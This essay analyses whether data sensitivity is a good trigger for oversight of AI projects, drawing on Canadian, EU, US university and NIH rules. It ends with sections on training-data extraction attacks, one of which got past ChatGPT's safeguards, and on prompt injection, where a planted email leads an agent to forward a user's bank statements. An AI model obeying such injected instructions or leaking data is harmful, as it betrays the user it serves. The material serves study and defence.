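# Is data sensitivity a sound basis for deciding which AI projects need oversight?

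## What a review trigger is and what makes data sensitive

Universities, hospitals, companies and government departments run more AI projects than they can examine closely, so they need a rule for choosing which ones must be reviewed by someone outside the project team. Under one common rule, projects that use medical records or confidential files go to a committee or a security office, while projects that use public or anonymous data go ahead without this review. The rule rests on the assumption that an AI project's risk rises and falls with the sensitivity of its data.

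A review trigger is the fact about a project that determines whether it gets reviewed at all. Writers on regulation use the word similarly. For example, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses which "regulatory trigger" should bring an AI developer under a statute.

"The project's data" can refer to several things. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large set of numbers that training adjusts by exposing the model to data. Training data is the material the model learns from, such as text, images or measurements. The resulting numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without ever seeing the training data. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data, often by someone other than the original developer. An agent is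 an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, rather than only answering questions. A team that fine-tunes a downloaded model may know its own few thousand examples well but have little idea what data the original developer used. If the team then turns the model into an agent, it will also process data that nobody listed on the application form.

### Whether, how strictly and by whom

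Setting up a review means deciding whether a project gets one, how strict it is, and who carries it out. People often treat these three decisions as one. Canada's federal government separates them in its rules for automated decisions.

In Canada, the trigger is how a system is used. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is in scope if it makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. That would include a tool that helps decide who receives a benefit, but presumably not one that indexes a department's own meeting notes, even if the notes are confidential.

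A questionnaire then determines the depth of review. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and a project's percentage score puts it in one of four impact levels. The 16 questions about data, which cover personal information, security classification and measures against bias, carry 55 points, more than any other group. A project with the maximum score on data and zero on everything else would score about 33%, enough for level II. A project with no points for data could still reach 67%, which is level III, but not level IV, which starts at 76%. Sensitive data cannot bring a Canadian system under the directive, but it can change how strict the directive's requirements are.

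According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the peer review a project needs depends on its level. Level I projects need none, levels II and III need at least one expert, and level IV needs at least two independent reports.

The first decision matters most, because if the answer is "no", nobody makes the other two. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in the public lists of AI uses that US agencies must file. Agencies classify their own uses, and the class determines whether they must answer questions about impact assessment, monitoring and appeals. Of 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 fell outside the successor category, "high-impact", in 2025, so agencies no longer had to answer those questions about them.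 For most of the 44, agencies gave no reason or only a template sentence, so a reader cannot tell whether the systems had become safer.

Some oversight schemes depend less on the trigger being accurate. *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, describes a commenter's proposal for a "baseline plus" scheme in which every system meets a basic standard and riskier ones take on additional duties. A project that such a scheme wrongly rates as low-risk still gets some scrutiny, whereas it would get none under an all-or-nothing trigger.

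Choosing who reviews a project also affects who decides what risks are acceptable. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford meeting of experts on advanced AI, calls setting acceptable risk levels a political matter that governments have so far left to the companies. In a university or a hospital, the choice is less visible. A rule that selects projects by their data tends to send them to whoever already looks after data, usually a privacy or security office, and that office will look for the problems it knows.

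### Why institutions use a proxy

Ideally an institution would rank projects by risk, meaning the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and start with the riskiest. Some industries can quantify this. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider such limits the ideal basis for decisions about AI too, but find the available risk estimates too unreliable to depend on.

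Risks are harder to assess before a project starts, because there is no system to test. The Government of Canada acknowledges that the risks of automated decisions are hard to anticipate fully during development, and has departments complete its questionnaire twice, once at the start of design and again before the system goes into production. For large general-purpose models, Caputo and colleagues think developers can make a reasonable forecast from the computing power, data and design they plan to use. They add that forecasting is harder for models specialised in fields such as biological research, where some of the most serious concerns about misuse arise.

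Reviewers are also scarce. The Government of Canada asks for experts with at least five years' relevant work experience, or a mix of education and experience that a department accepts instead, and suggests allowing one to three months for each review. Meanwhile, the number of projects is growing. Das and colleagues counted 710 entries in the US federal inventory for 2023 and 3,611 for 2025. Most institutions cannot review every project at that depth, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that too broad a scope diverts regulators' limited expertise from the cases that most need it.

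So institutions fall back on a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for something hard to observe. The law relies on proxies constantly. The law article *The Governance Misspecification Problem* borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer: "Speed Limit 55" is far easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. Ball and Ramakrishnan severely criticize one proxy, the computing power used to train a model, but they don't object to proxies as such.

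Heim and Koessler argue that any first filter for AI models must use something that people can measure easily and early, which for now rules out both risk estimates and tests of what a model can do. Data sensitivity does well by that standard as a review trigger, because a team usually knows which data it wants before it writes any code, and the data often has a classification already. But Heim and Koessler also value a measure that tracks risk and that developers cannot easily get around, and data sensitivity is less clearly suitable in those respects. A team can often switch to de-identified data, meaning data about people without their names and other direct identifiers, and so change its answer on the review form without changing what the finished system does.

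### Three meanings of "sensitive"

In privacy law, data is sensitive when it identifies or describes people in ways that could be used against them. The European Union's data protection law gives extra protection to data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and sexual orientation, among other categories. Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, considers this approach a dead end because the categories have unclear boundaries and machine learning can infer the protected facts from ordinary ones, so nearly all personal data could count as sensitive. A trigger that covered all this data would select almost every project that involves people, while one limited to the listed categories would miss projects that infer the protected facts. Solove would base the law on harm and risk instead. That is a sound principle for privacy law, but a trigger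 based on it would require the institution to assess harm and risk, which it could not observe.

The glossary entry *sensitivity*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term for information security as the importance an owner assigns to information to mark its need for protection. Trade secrets, unpublished results and security plans are sensitive in this sense even if they don't mention anyone.

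In practice the personal and proprietary meanings tend to merge. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2017) places personal privacy and proprietary information together under "confidentiality", and grades both by how much damage unauthorised disclosure would do to the organisation or to individuals. *Data Sensitivity*, another glossary entry, from Virginia's state technology agency (VITA), covers harm to the state's interests, its programmes and the privacy of individuals. Under either definition, the reviewer asks how badly a leak would harm the people the data describes or the body that holds it. This is the ordinary sense of "data sensitivity", and most rules that select projects by their data use it.

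Data can also be sensitive because it would help someone build something dangerous. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon is an obvious example. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, apply this idea to AI by proposing five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort biological data by the dangerous capabilities it could give a model. A capability is what a model can do, whatever data it was built from. They say their focus on controlling such data before developers can get it is relatively rare in AI governance, where most work deals with training, weights or a model's answers.

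Their proposal is partly inspired by the protection of private data, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) described it as governing certain biological data the way institutions already handle sensitive health records. Restricted access and access logs can protect both kinds of data, but the comparison doesn't help in deciding which data to restrict. Exposing a health record can harm the patient it describes, and removing the patient's name makes the record safer. A hazardous scientific dataset may have no names to remove, and its owner may be glad to publish it. Once it is public, the owner has no secret left to protect, but the hazard is as great as before or greater. An official who asks only about privacy and confidentiality could answer both questions correctly and still approve the dataset. To recognize the hazard, the official would have to ask what a model could do after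 learning from the data, and that question about capability requires a different kind of expert.

### Misses and false alarms

Any proxy will make two kinds of mistakes. A miss is a hazardous project that the trigger does not select, so nobody reviews the hazard. A false alarm is a harmless project that the trigger does select, which takes up reviewers' time and delays useful work. Lawyers call rules that produce misses underinclusive and rules that produce false alarms overinclusive.

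One way to judge a review trigger is to compare the number of hazardous projects it catches with the number that a random selection of the same size would catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institution has 1,000 AI projects, of which 50 are hazardous and 300 use sensitive data. It reviews only those 300, and its reviewers recognise every hazard they see. If hazard is unrelated to sensitivity, about 5% of the 300 will be hazardous, the same rate as among all 1,000, so the reviews will catch about 15 hazardous projects, no more than if the institution had chosen 300 projects at random. If 40 of the 50 hazardous projects use sensitive data, the same 300 reviews will catch 40. If hazardous projects are less likely than other projects to use sensitive data, the rule will catch fewer than random selection would.

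| How hazard relates to sensitive data | Hazards caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relation | about 15 | about 35 | about 285 |
| 40 of the 50 hazardous projects use it | 40 | 10 | 260 |
| 5 of the 50 hazardous projects use it | 5 | 45 | 295 |

The institution does the same amount of work in every row. In the second row, it would have to review about 800 projects at random to catch as many hazards as the rule catches in 300. The rule therefore saves about 500 reviews, even though 260 of the 300 find no hazard, so a high number of false alarms doesn't prove that a trigger is bad. The rows differ in the correlation between hazard and sensitivity, and someone has to show that this correlation exists.

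An institution that reviews only the 300 projects its trigger selects can't tell how strongly data sensitivity is related to hazards, because it never sees the hazards it misses. If its reviewers find 40 hazards, they may well feel the system is working, but the other 700 projects could hold ten more or a hundred more, and the files would look the same. To find out, the institution can review a random sample of the projects the trigger let through. In a sample of 100, it should expect about five hazards if there is no relation and only one or two if the relation is as strong as in the second row. One sample of that size would be noisy, but several years of samples would settle the question.

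Counting projects also treats all hazards as equal. A trigger that catches 40 of 50 hazardous projects may still miss the one that could hurt thousands of people.

Whether data sensitivity is a sound trigger depends on which harm the institution is trying to prevent. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* illustrates this with "no vehicles in the park", a rule the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made famous. The rule is too broad if its purpose is to prevent diesel fumes, because it bans vehicles that emit none, and too narrow if its purpose is to prevent loud music, because it admits people carrying speakers. Similarly, if the harm is the exposure of patients' records, its link to sensitive data is close to true by definition, since a project without such records has none to expose. If the harm is a model helping an attacker break into computers, the link isn't true by definition, so the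 institution would need evidence for it.

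## How rules based on data sensitivity pick projects for review

Many institutions assume, usually without writing it down, that the risky AI projects are the ones with sensitive data. Their review forms ask about data early, and the answer decides whether the team has to answer any more questions. Universities' rules for AI tools work this way, and the US rules for research on people mostly do too. The European Union and Canada also ask what a system does, so a project there can need close review without using any sensitive data.

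### University data classes

The University of Pittsburgh classifies its data as public, private or restricted. Under its standard for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video), staff and students may put public data into any such system, but private and restricted data only into tools the university has approved for that class. The approved tools use private language models that do not pass the data on. Anyone who wants to use an unapproved tool must request an evaluation, which starts with a security assessment of the vendor.

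A user therefore only has to classify the data. If it is public, no further step is needed. Either of the other two classes can lead to an outside check, but that check covers the tool and its vendor rather than the user's project.

The university classifies projects by data sensitivity because some AI companies keep what users submit and train later models on it, and another user can sometimes recover the raw data. The data's class is an excellent trigger for reviewing that risk, because data that is already public can't leak. The standard also forbids some uses, such as impersonating people, falsifying research results and spreading disinformation, but it doesn't require a review to check for them. A team could fine-tune a model on published papers and connect it to laboratory equipment without breaking the data rule. If the team's purpose was malicious, it would be violating the standard,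 but nobody would have reviewed the project beforehand.

The University of Texas at Austin has a similar rule. People there may use published data freely with AI tools, but may use controlled or confidential data only with tools that the university manages under a contract protecting the data. The university also bars people from using AI tools to produce unpublished research, legal advice, recruitment or personnel decisions, or grades, whatever data they use. A manager who ranked job applicants from their public web pages would therefore break the Texas rule, while Pittsburgh's data classes would miss the case because every input was public. Texas calls the results of the barred uses "non-public outputs", which suggests that it was worried about confidentiality here too, although a hiring decision mostly affects the applicant. Because the rule bans these uses, it gives nobody the job of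 deciding whether a borderline project is acceptable.

The University of St. Thomas' *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* (2026) instead sorts tools by what they can do on their own. Tier 1 tools answer questions and generate content but cannot act on any system. Tier 2 tools sit inside the university's business software and make recommendations that a person must approve. Tier 3 tools carry out tasks themselves and may access local files, browser sessions, code or cloud systems. Tier 4 tools coordinate work across several university systems with little or no human intervention, and need executive review.

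The two approaches give nearly opposite answers for some projects:

| Project | Data-class rule (University of Pittsburgh) | Autonomy tiers (University of St. Thomas) |
|---|---|---|
| A chat tool that summarises confidential staff files and cannot act | Approved tools only | Tier 1, "light governance" |
| An agent that edits code and cloud systems, using only public data | Any tool | Tier 3, "action governance" |

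A university that used only the tiers would give the staff files too little scrutiny, so it would need separate rules for confidential records. But unlike data classes, the tiers can account for features that vendors add to existing products. An update may let a chat assistant send emails or run code, for example. The University of St. Thomas expects tools to move between tiers when this happens, and looks at which functions are switched on rather than at the product's name. Under a data-class rule, the update wouldn't affect how the tool is reviewed, because the data would be the same.

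### Research on human subjects

In the United States, research that the federal government conducts or funds must follow the Common Rule, a regulation that protects research participants. The rule requires an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that most universities and research hospitals have, to approve research on human subjects before it begins. Whether an AI project needs IRB review depends on a series of definitions, which SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) goes through one by one. SACHRP is the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research participants, so its interpretations are influential but not binding.

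First, the project must be research, which the rule defines as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Some people argue that collecting data only to train or check an algorithm is not research. SACHRP agrees if the team will apply the algorithm only to the original dataset. If the team is building a tool for other people or for future data, SACHRP compares the work to developing a diagnostic test and wants the same degree of oversight.

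Next, the project must have a human subject, meaning a living individual. The researcher must either obtain information about that person by interacting with them, or obtain, use, study, analyse or generate "identifiable private information" about them. Most AI teams never meet the people in their data, so the second condition is the relevant one for them.

Because of the exemptions, by SACHRP's account, a board would have to review a study of existing data only if the data was not publicly available, the researcher could readily tell whose it was, and no other privacy regime already covered it, such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Studies of social media posts are exempt because the posts count as public, and studies of medical records without names are exempt because the researcher can't readily identify the patients. Even a study of identifiable medical records can be exempt when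 HIPAA governs their use. So the Common Rule does not quite select by sensitivity. A patient's psychiatric history is highly sensitive, but a study of it may still be exempt because another law protects it or because someone has deleted the name.

The few AI studies that pass all these filters would probably get a light review. SACHRP expects boards to class them as minimal risk, use the expedited procedure, and waive informed consent because the research would not be practicable otherwise. It considers much AI research "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants. The exemptions date from before AI and very large datasets were common, and they rest on the assumption that a dataset won't be combined with others. Once researchers can combine datasets, removing the names from one no longer guarantees its subjects' anonymity.

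Boards are also limited in which harms they may consider when they review a project. Under the Common Rule, they should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained among the risks of the research. SACHRP thinks most boards would take this to exclude harms to groups, such as profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. Suppose a team trains a model on identifiable voice recordings to detect depression. The board can require the team to store the recordings securely, but on the usual reading it can't object that insurers might use the finished model to refuse people cover. It may still count the model's benefits to society, an imbalance that SACHRP criticises. Changing what triggers review would not solve this by itself, because boards would still have to ignore the same harms. SACHRP suggests that boards could learn from tools such as Stanford's Ethics and Society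 Review, which makes ethical reflection a condition of research funding.

One university has moved the trigger. The University of Washington's *For the Record* (2025), a newsletter for its researchers, announced that from September 2, 2025 some AI research on de-identified data would need IRB review for the first time. Three conditions must all hold:

- someone from the School of Medicine leads the research
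- the research uses data from UW Medicine, the university's health system
- the data would fall into the top two of the university's risk levels if someone re-identified it, as health information, financial account details and records of illegal behaviour would

A project that would otherwise need review is exempt if its data stays inside a secure UW Medicine environment. It is also exempt if a certified "honest broker", an intermediary who prepares data for researchers, has found the risk of re-identification low.

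This trigger is better than the one it replaced, because a team can no longer avoid review just by deleting names. But the University of Washington says it made the change because of re-identification, and every part of the new rule addresses that harm. Keeping the training data on a secure server exempts a model from review, but doesn't make the model any less likely to give dangerously wrong advice about cancer. This second exemption may be too generous even for privacy. As worded, it depends on where the data stays and does not mention a model that the team trains on the data and then takes elsewhere, although a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data.

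The university also lets researchers decide for themselves whether the new rule covers them, without applying for a formal determination. This saves work for the office that runs the boards. But the office then has no file on a project whose team misread the conditions, so it would have trouble finding out how often that happens.

Boards can ask broader questions about the projects they do receive. In *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, Huang (2026) describes how this works at Emory University, where he has reviewed for the IRB since 2016. He is giving his own view, not official policy. Study teams fill in a form on AI and machine learning, and a human expert in AI joins the review if the study's concerns require one. For a study that sends data to an outside AI service, Huang first asks what data the team is sending. If the data is credibly de-identified and the outputs don't affect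 participants or their care, he thinks the AI risk is usually low.

But his reasons for calling in an expert are mostly about what the system does. They include a chatbot that talks to participants without a fixed script, a model that influences diagnosis or eligibility, and an agent that can act on clinical systems. Only one reason, distributing a model trained on identifiable information, is purely about data. A fixed model that outlines brain tumours on old MRI scans needs no expert, although medical scans are sensitive by almost any definition. A chatbot that advises participants about a cancer diagnosis probably needs one.

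Emory's form therefore uses much more than data sensitivity to decide how closely to review a study, but it can't make up for what the Common Rule leaves out at the start. Huang treats an AI problem as the board's responsibility only when it affects human subjects and could change what the board requires, so harm to anyone else remains outside its review.

### The EU's data protection impact assessment

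European law has a trigger that looks more like a risk test. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The GDPR applies only if the organisation is processing personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. If it is, the organisation must then judge whether high risk is likely, which is awkward because it has to estimate the risk before it knows whether a DPIA is required.

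To make this judgement easier, the EU's national data protection authorities issued guidelines in 2017 with nine criteria. Four of them describe the data and the people in it:

- sensitive or highly personal data
- data about vulnerable people, such as children, patients or employees
- data on a large scale
- datasets that the organisation has matched or combined

The other five describe what the organisation does:

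- evaluating or scoring people
- making automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- monitoring people systematically
- using new technology
- processing that can prevent people from exercising a right or obtaining a service or contract

As a rule of thumb, a project that meets two of the nine criteria needs an assessment. But the authorities say one can be enough, and they let an organisation whose project meets two conclude that the risk isn't high if it records its reasons.

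Sensitive data is thus neither necessary nor, in most cases, sufficient to require an assessment. A retailer that uses a new AI system to score customers and refuse some of them credit meets at least three criteria, even if its only data about them is their purchases. A small clinic that keeps its patients' files in an ordinary database may meet two, sensitive data and vulnerable people, but the regulation suggests that an individual doctor's files shouldn't make an assessment compulsory. Of the 36 possible pairs of criteria, 28 do not include sensitive data, though some pairs are far more common than others.

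So the complaint that a rule treats sensitive data as if it were the same thing as risk applies much less to the GDPR than to the university rules. The GDPR's weak point for AI is its first test, which is whether a project uses personal data. If a team trains a model on computer code or chemical structures, with no personal data in the set, the project is never assessed against the nine criteria, however many other features of a risky project it has.

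Organisations also write these assessments themselves, and need to consult the regulator beforehand only if a high risk remains after they have taken steps to reduce it. They may rate their own risks too low. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the football club FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and was still fined under Article 35. The case shows that a regulator can punish an inadequate assessment. This gives organisations some incentive to do the assessment well, but a fine comes after they have made their choices.

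The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, adopted a standard template for the assessments on March 10, 2026, according to the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), and put it out for public consultation. The EDPB's April announcement, *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), presents the template as a way to make organisations' reports more uniform, and leaves the basic trigger for an assessment, likely high risk, unchanged.

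The other development concerns the first question. EU legislators are negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states agreed in October 2026 on a position that keeps the existing definition of personal data. A narrower definition would have let more projects drop out of the screening at the first question, including some that meet several of the nine criteria. The definition could still change in the upcoming talks among the EU institutions.

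### Canada's questionnaire, worked through

In Canada, data plays no part in the trigger and matters only in the questionnaire that sets a system's impact level. The Government of Canada published the current point values in May 2026:

| Area | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13% |
| System | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 52 | 31% |
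| Data | 55 | 33% |
| Total | 169 | |

Data can add up to 55 points, which is more than the system's impact on people's rights, health and finances can add, and nearly seven times as many as the type of decision can. A system with the worst possible answers in every other area would still need about 15 points from data to move from level III to level IV. A system with all 55 points from data would need about 32 points from the other areas to move from level II to level III.

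Departments can also earn up to 77 points for measures that reduce risk, such as consulting outsiders or keeping an audit trail. If they earn at least 80% of these points, the questionnaire takes 15% off the risk score. Even with that reduction, a system with every risk point except those for data would stay in level III, at 57%, and one with only the risk points for data would stay in level II, at 28%.

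Before it was amended in June 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision at both level III and level IV. A department's deputy head could approve a level III system, but a level IV system needed the approval of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. A system that scored no points for its data could not have reached level IV, however grave its effects, so it would not have needed the ministers' approval.

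This limit probably affects few systems. A system that helps decide about a person's benefits or visa will nearly always use that person's information, so it will score points for data. The exceptions are likely to be systems that help with decisions about businesses and products. For example, the Government of Canada lists the authorisation of a new drug as an administrative decision. A system supporting that decision might score low for personal information even though a mistake could harm many patients.

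The 55 points also cover more than sensitivity. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists 14 main questions about data. Only two are about sensitivity in the ordinary sense. One asks whether the system uses personal information, with several follow-up questions, and the other asks for the highest security classification of its input data. Three are about quality, asking whether the data represents the people the system serves, whether it contains biases, and whether anyone checks that personal information is accurate. Most of the others are about where the data comes from and how it reaches the system, such as who collected it and whether it comes from several sources.

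That document does not list the points for each answer, but finished assessments do. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers an employment insurance system that was scored on an older version of the questionnaire. When new information arrives about an old claim, an officer has to recalculate the benefit, and the department generates about 300,000 of these tasks a year. The system predicts whether the benefit would go up, go down or stay the same, so the department can close the cases where nothing would change and give officers the rest.

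The department's answers came to 30 points, which put the system in level I, with no peer review. Of these, 18 came from data:

| Type of data question | What earned points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Personal information (4), used in decisions about the same people (2), a low security classification (1) | 7 |
| Source and connections | Several data sources (4), links to other IT systems (4), who controls the data (1), who collected the training data (1) and the input data (1) | 11 |

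Connecting to another IT system counted as much as using personal information. The older version treated data quality as risk reduction, so the department earned mitigation points for testing for bias.

The remaining 12 points covered everything else, including one point for the effect on people's economic interests. Yet the department described the worst case as the system labeling a claim "no change" when it deserves a higher benefit, which means someone may not get money they are owed. The department reports that the system is 90% accurate in finding claims with no change. Officers check a random selection of these claims and recalculate whenever a claimant asks. Level I may well be right for this system. But more than half of its score came from facts about data that have little to do with the harm that most concerned the department, and those facts would have been much the same if the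 system had been 60% accurate.

Data's share of the points has fallen slightly, from 35% (44 of 126) in an earlier Government of Canada scoring table to about a third now, as officials have added questions on other subjects. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* explains that officials set the points for each question by judging how significant it is compared with the others. That is a reasonable way to begin, but comparing past scores with the complaints and errors that followed would show whether data should have a third of the total.

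A project can use sensitive data and still get a low impact rating. The Canadian government uses automation to process some passport applications, which contain personal information, and its *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports* reports an assessment of "little to no impact". Officers still handle first-time, children's and complex applications, and make every decision to refuse a passport, so people still decide the worst outcomes. A rule based only on data sensitivity could not have taken that into account.

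The government tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that buys a system without learning much about it can therefore score lower than one that investigates and finds problems. For example, a team that has adapted a downloaded model may have no idea who collected the training data. The lowest-scoring answer is presumably "your institution", even though that is the only answer the team knows is false. Two questions, on whether the data is representative and whether it is biased, do offer "unsure" and require an explanation. The department can also correct its early guesses in the second assessment, before the system goes into use. Even so, giving unknown answers the highest score would encourage teams to find out, though it would also cause more false alarms.

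Some systems never go through the questionnaire. The directive excludes research and experimentation to avoid burdening researchers, and covers a system only once it affects real clients or is about to. A Canadian department could therefore experiment for years before anyone had to calculate a score, although its privacy and security rules would apply throughout. The Common Rule, by contrast, covers only research, so an American hospital's IRB might examine a model while a team is studying it but have no authority over it once doctors use it routinely.

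### Who writes the rules

The offices behind these rules help explain why data comes up so early. Pittsburgh's standard comes from Pitt Digital, the university's technology department, which says it is responsible for protecting computing resources, including university data. At UT Austin, the lawyers, compliance staff, information security office and business contracts office wrote the guidance together. In Canada, departments should consult their privacy office about systems that use personal information, and privacy officials review each assessment before publication. People in these jobs already have data classifications and breach procedures, so it is natural for them to extend both to AI.

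A handful of published rules can show that institutions of several kinds rely on the underlying assumption, but not what share of institutions do. Counting the organisations that leave AI to their privacy team wouldn't settle this either, because the choice of team doesn't determine what the team asks. Huang's board exists to protect research participants, and he still wants to know whether an AI system can act on its own. A privacy office could ask the same thing, and an engineering office could approve without review every project that uses public data. It would be better to collect the intake forms of a random sample of institutions and note which answer on each form lets a project go ahead without review.

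## The harms that sensitive data does predict

Review forms ask about data early partly because privacy and security offices write them, but the question is also justified because some harms can't happen without sensitive data. If a hospital's model reveals a patient's history to a stranger, that history must have been in its training data or in files it could open.

### Models that repeat their training data

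A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar and common facts, but training makes the exact wording of some passages so probable that the model can reproduce them. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call recovering a memorised passage from the model extraction.

Carlini and colleagues gave an early demonstration of training data extraction in 2021. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes how they had a model generate large amounts of text, sometimes prompting it with snippets from the internet. They then ranked the output by signs that it came from the training data, such as a passage being unusually predictable to the model. This kind of attack needs only the model's output, not its weights. According to *Characterizing Memorization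 in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the early work recovered hundreds of passages word for word, including rare and sensitive ones.

A common test now uses text that researchers know was in the training data. In the usual version, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers take 100 tokens of that text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50. Most studies have counted only exact matches, so a patient record reproduced with one date changed would not count as a leak.

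*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Larger models memorise more, and models are more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times in the training data. Longer prompts also extract more of the memorised text.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* reports that some models with public weights have memorised certain copyrighted books so fully that researchers could reconstruct nearly the whole text. Hospital records are probably less exposed, because a popular book may appear in web data many times, whole or in quotations, while a patient's record may appear only once. But the early attacks recovered rare passages too, and a single leaked record is enough to harm the patient.

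A hospital also cannot rely on a chatbot's safeguards to stop it from revealing memorised text. Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from various models and found an attack that got past ChatGPT's safeguards. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (November 2026) still describes near-verbatim copying by large commercial models as a practical risk.

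Extraction tests can overstate or understate how much a model has memorised. A model may produce a training passage because the passage is easy to guess, or because the words are already in the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends running the same test on similar text that the model never trained on. In one of its examples, capable models reproduced both kinds of text at essentially the same rate, because they were only copying from the prompt. But a failed extraction doesn't prove that a model has memorised nothing, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* points out, because someone may find a better attack later.

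*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) defines "counterfactual memorisation" as how much better models perform on a record when it was in their training data than when it was not. This definition deals with the guessing problem. Measuring counterfactual memorisation requires training several models on different subsets of the data. That would be far too expensive for a large general-purpose model, but a hospital that fine-tunes a small one might be able to afford it.

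A model can memorise only what was in its training data, as *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) also notes. The data's class therefore indicates the worst that extraction could expose, but not how likely extraction is. That likelihood depends on the model's size, on repetition in the data and on who can query the model, all of which a reviewer can ask about once the data has triggered a review.

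### NIH's rule for models trained on genomic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps some human genomic data in repositories that only approved researchers may use. On March 28, 2025, it posted a notice about using this data with generative AI. NIH was concerned that researchers might unintentionally disclose data when they share AI tools, according to WashU's *NIH Guidance on Genomic Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

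NIH's policy already barred researchers from sharing the genomic data with anyone unauthorised, which ruled out pasting it into a public chatbot. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) restates this rule and adds restrictions on the models themselves. Researchers may still train a generative model on the data with NIH's approval, but they may share the model and its weights only with collaborators who are also approved to use the data. They may not keep the model when the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project to continue using it.

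NIH called the restrictions a temporary pause and asked the public how it should protect the data in the longer term. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, linked the pause to the risk that models memorise sensitive data and leak it.

If a trained model may contain pieces of its training data, it is reasonable to restrict the model in much the same way as the data. NIH bases its restrictions on the data's class, but also applies them to models trained on that data. This closes a gap in the University of Washington's new IRB rule, which exempts data in a secure environment without mentioning models that leave it.

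The drawback is that NIH also restricts models that have memorised nothing. A team can't easily prove that its model is one of them, because failing to extract training data doesn't show that the model memorised none. Testing is even harder with genomic data because people share most of their DNA. A model that produces a correct stretch of a participant's genome may only have learned what human genomes have in common. A fair test would have to compare participants with similar people whose genomes were not in the training data.

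Scientists without access to the data can't examine the model or build on it. In March 2026, the American Medical Informatics Association commented on a draft NIH policy for controlled-access data. It asked for a flexible framework based on risk instead of "rigid data-type categorizations", and for explicit support for reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. The second request seems easier to meet, because other researchers could check a model inside the secure environment without anyone taking a copy out. To adopt a risk-based framework, NIH would have to decide how much memorisation is acceptable, and current tests measure it only roughly.

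According to the CITI Program, the draft policy covers NIH-supported research that generates human data but excludes studies that use only non-human data. That boundary is sensible for protecting the people who gave their DNA, but it would be the wrong one for finding biological models that could help someone cause harm.

### Private data in the hands of an agent

A model can also leak data it never trained on. An agent may open a mailbox or database while it works, and an attacker may be able to control what it does there. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions into text the agent will read, such as an email or web page. The injected text can lead the agent to ignore its developer's instructions or carry out unauthorised tasks. In a passage that mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces, Meta calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness"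 of all language models.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads new messages from various senders, looks through the user's existing mail, and sends replies. Suppose an attacker sends it a message telling it to find the user's bank statements and forward them. If Email-Bot follows the instruction, the attacker gets the statements without breaking into the mailbox.

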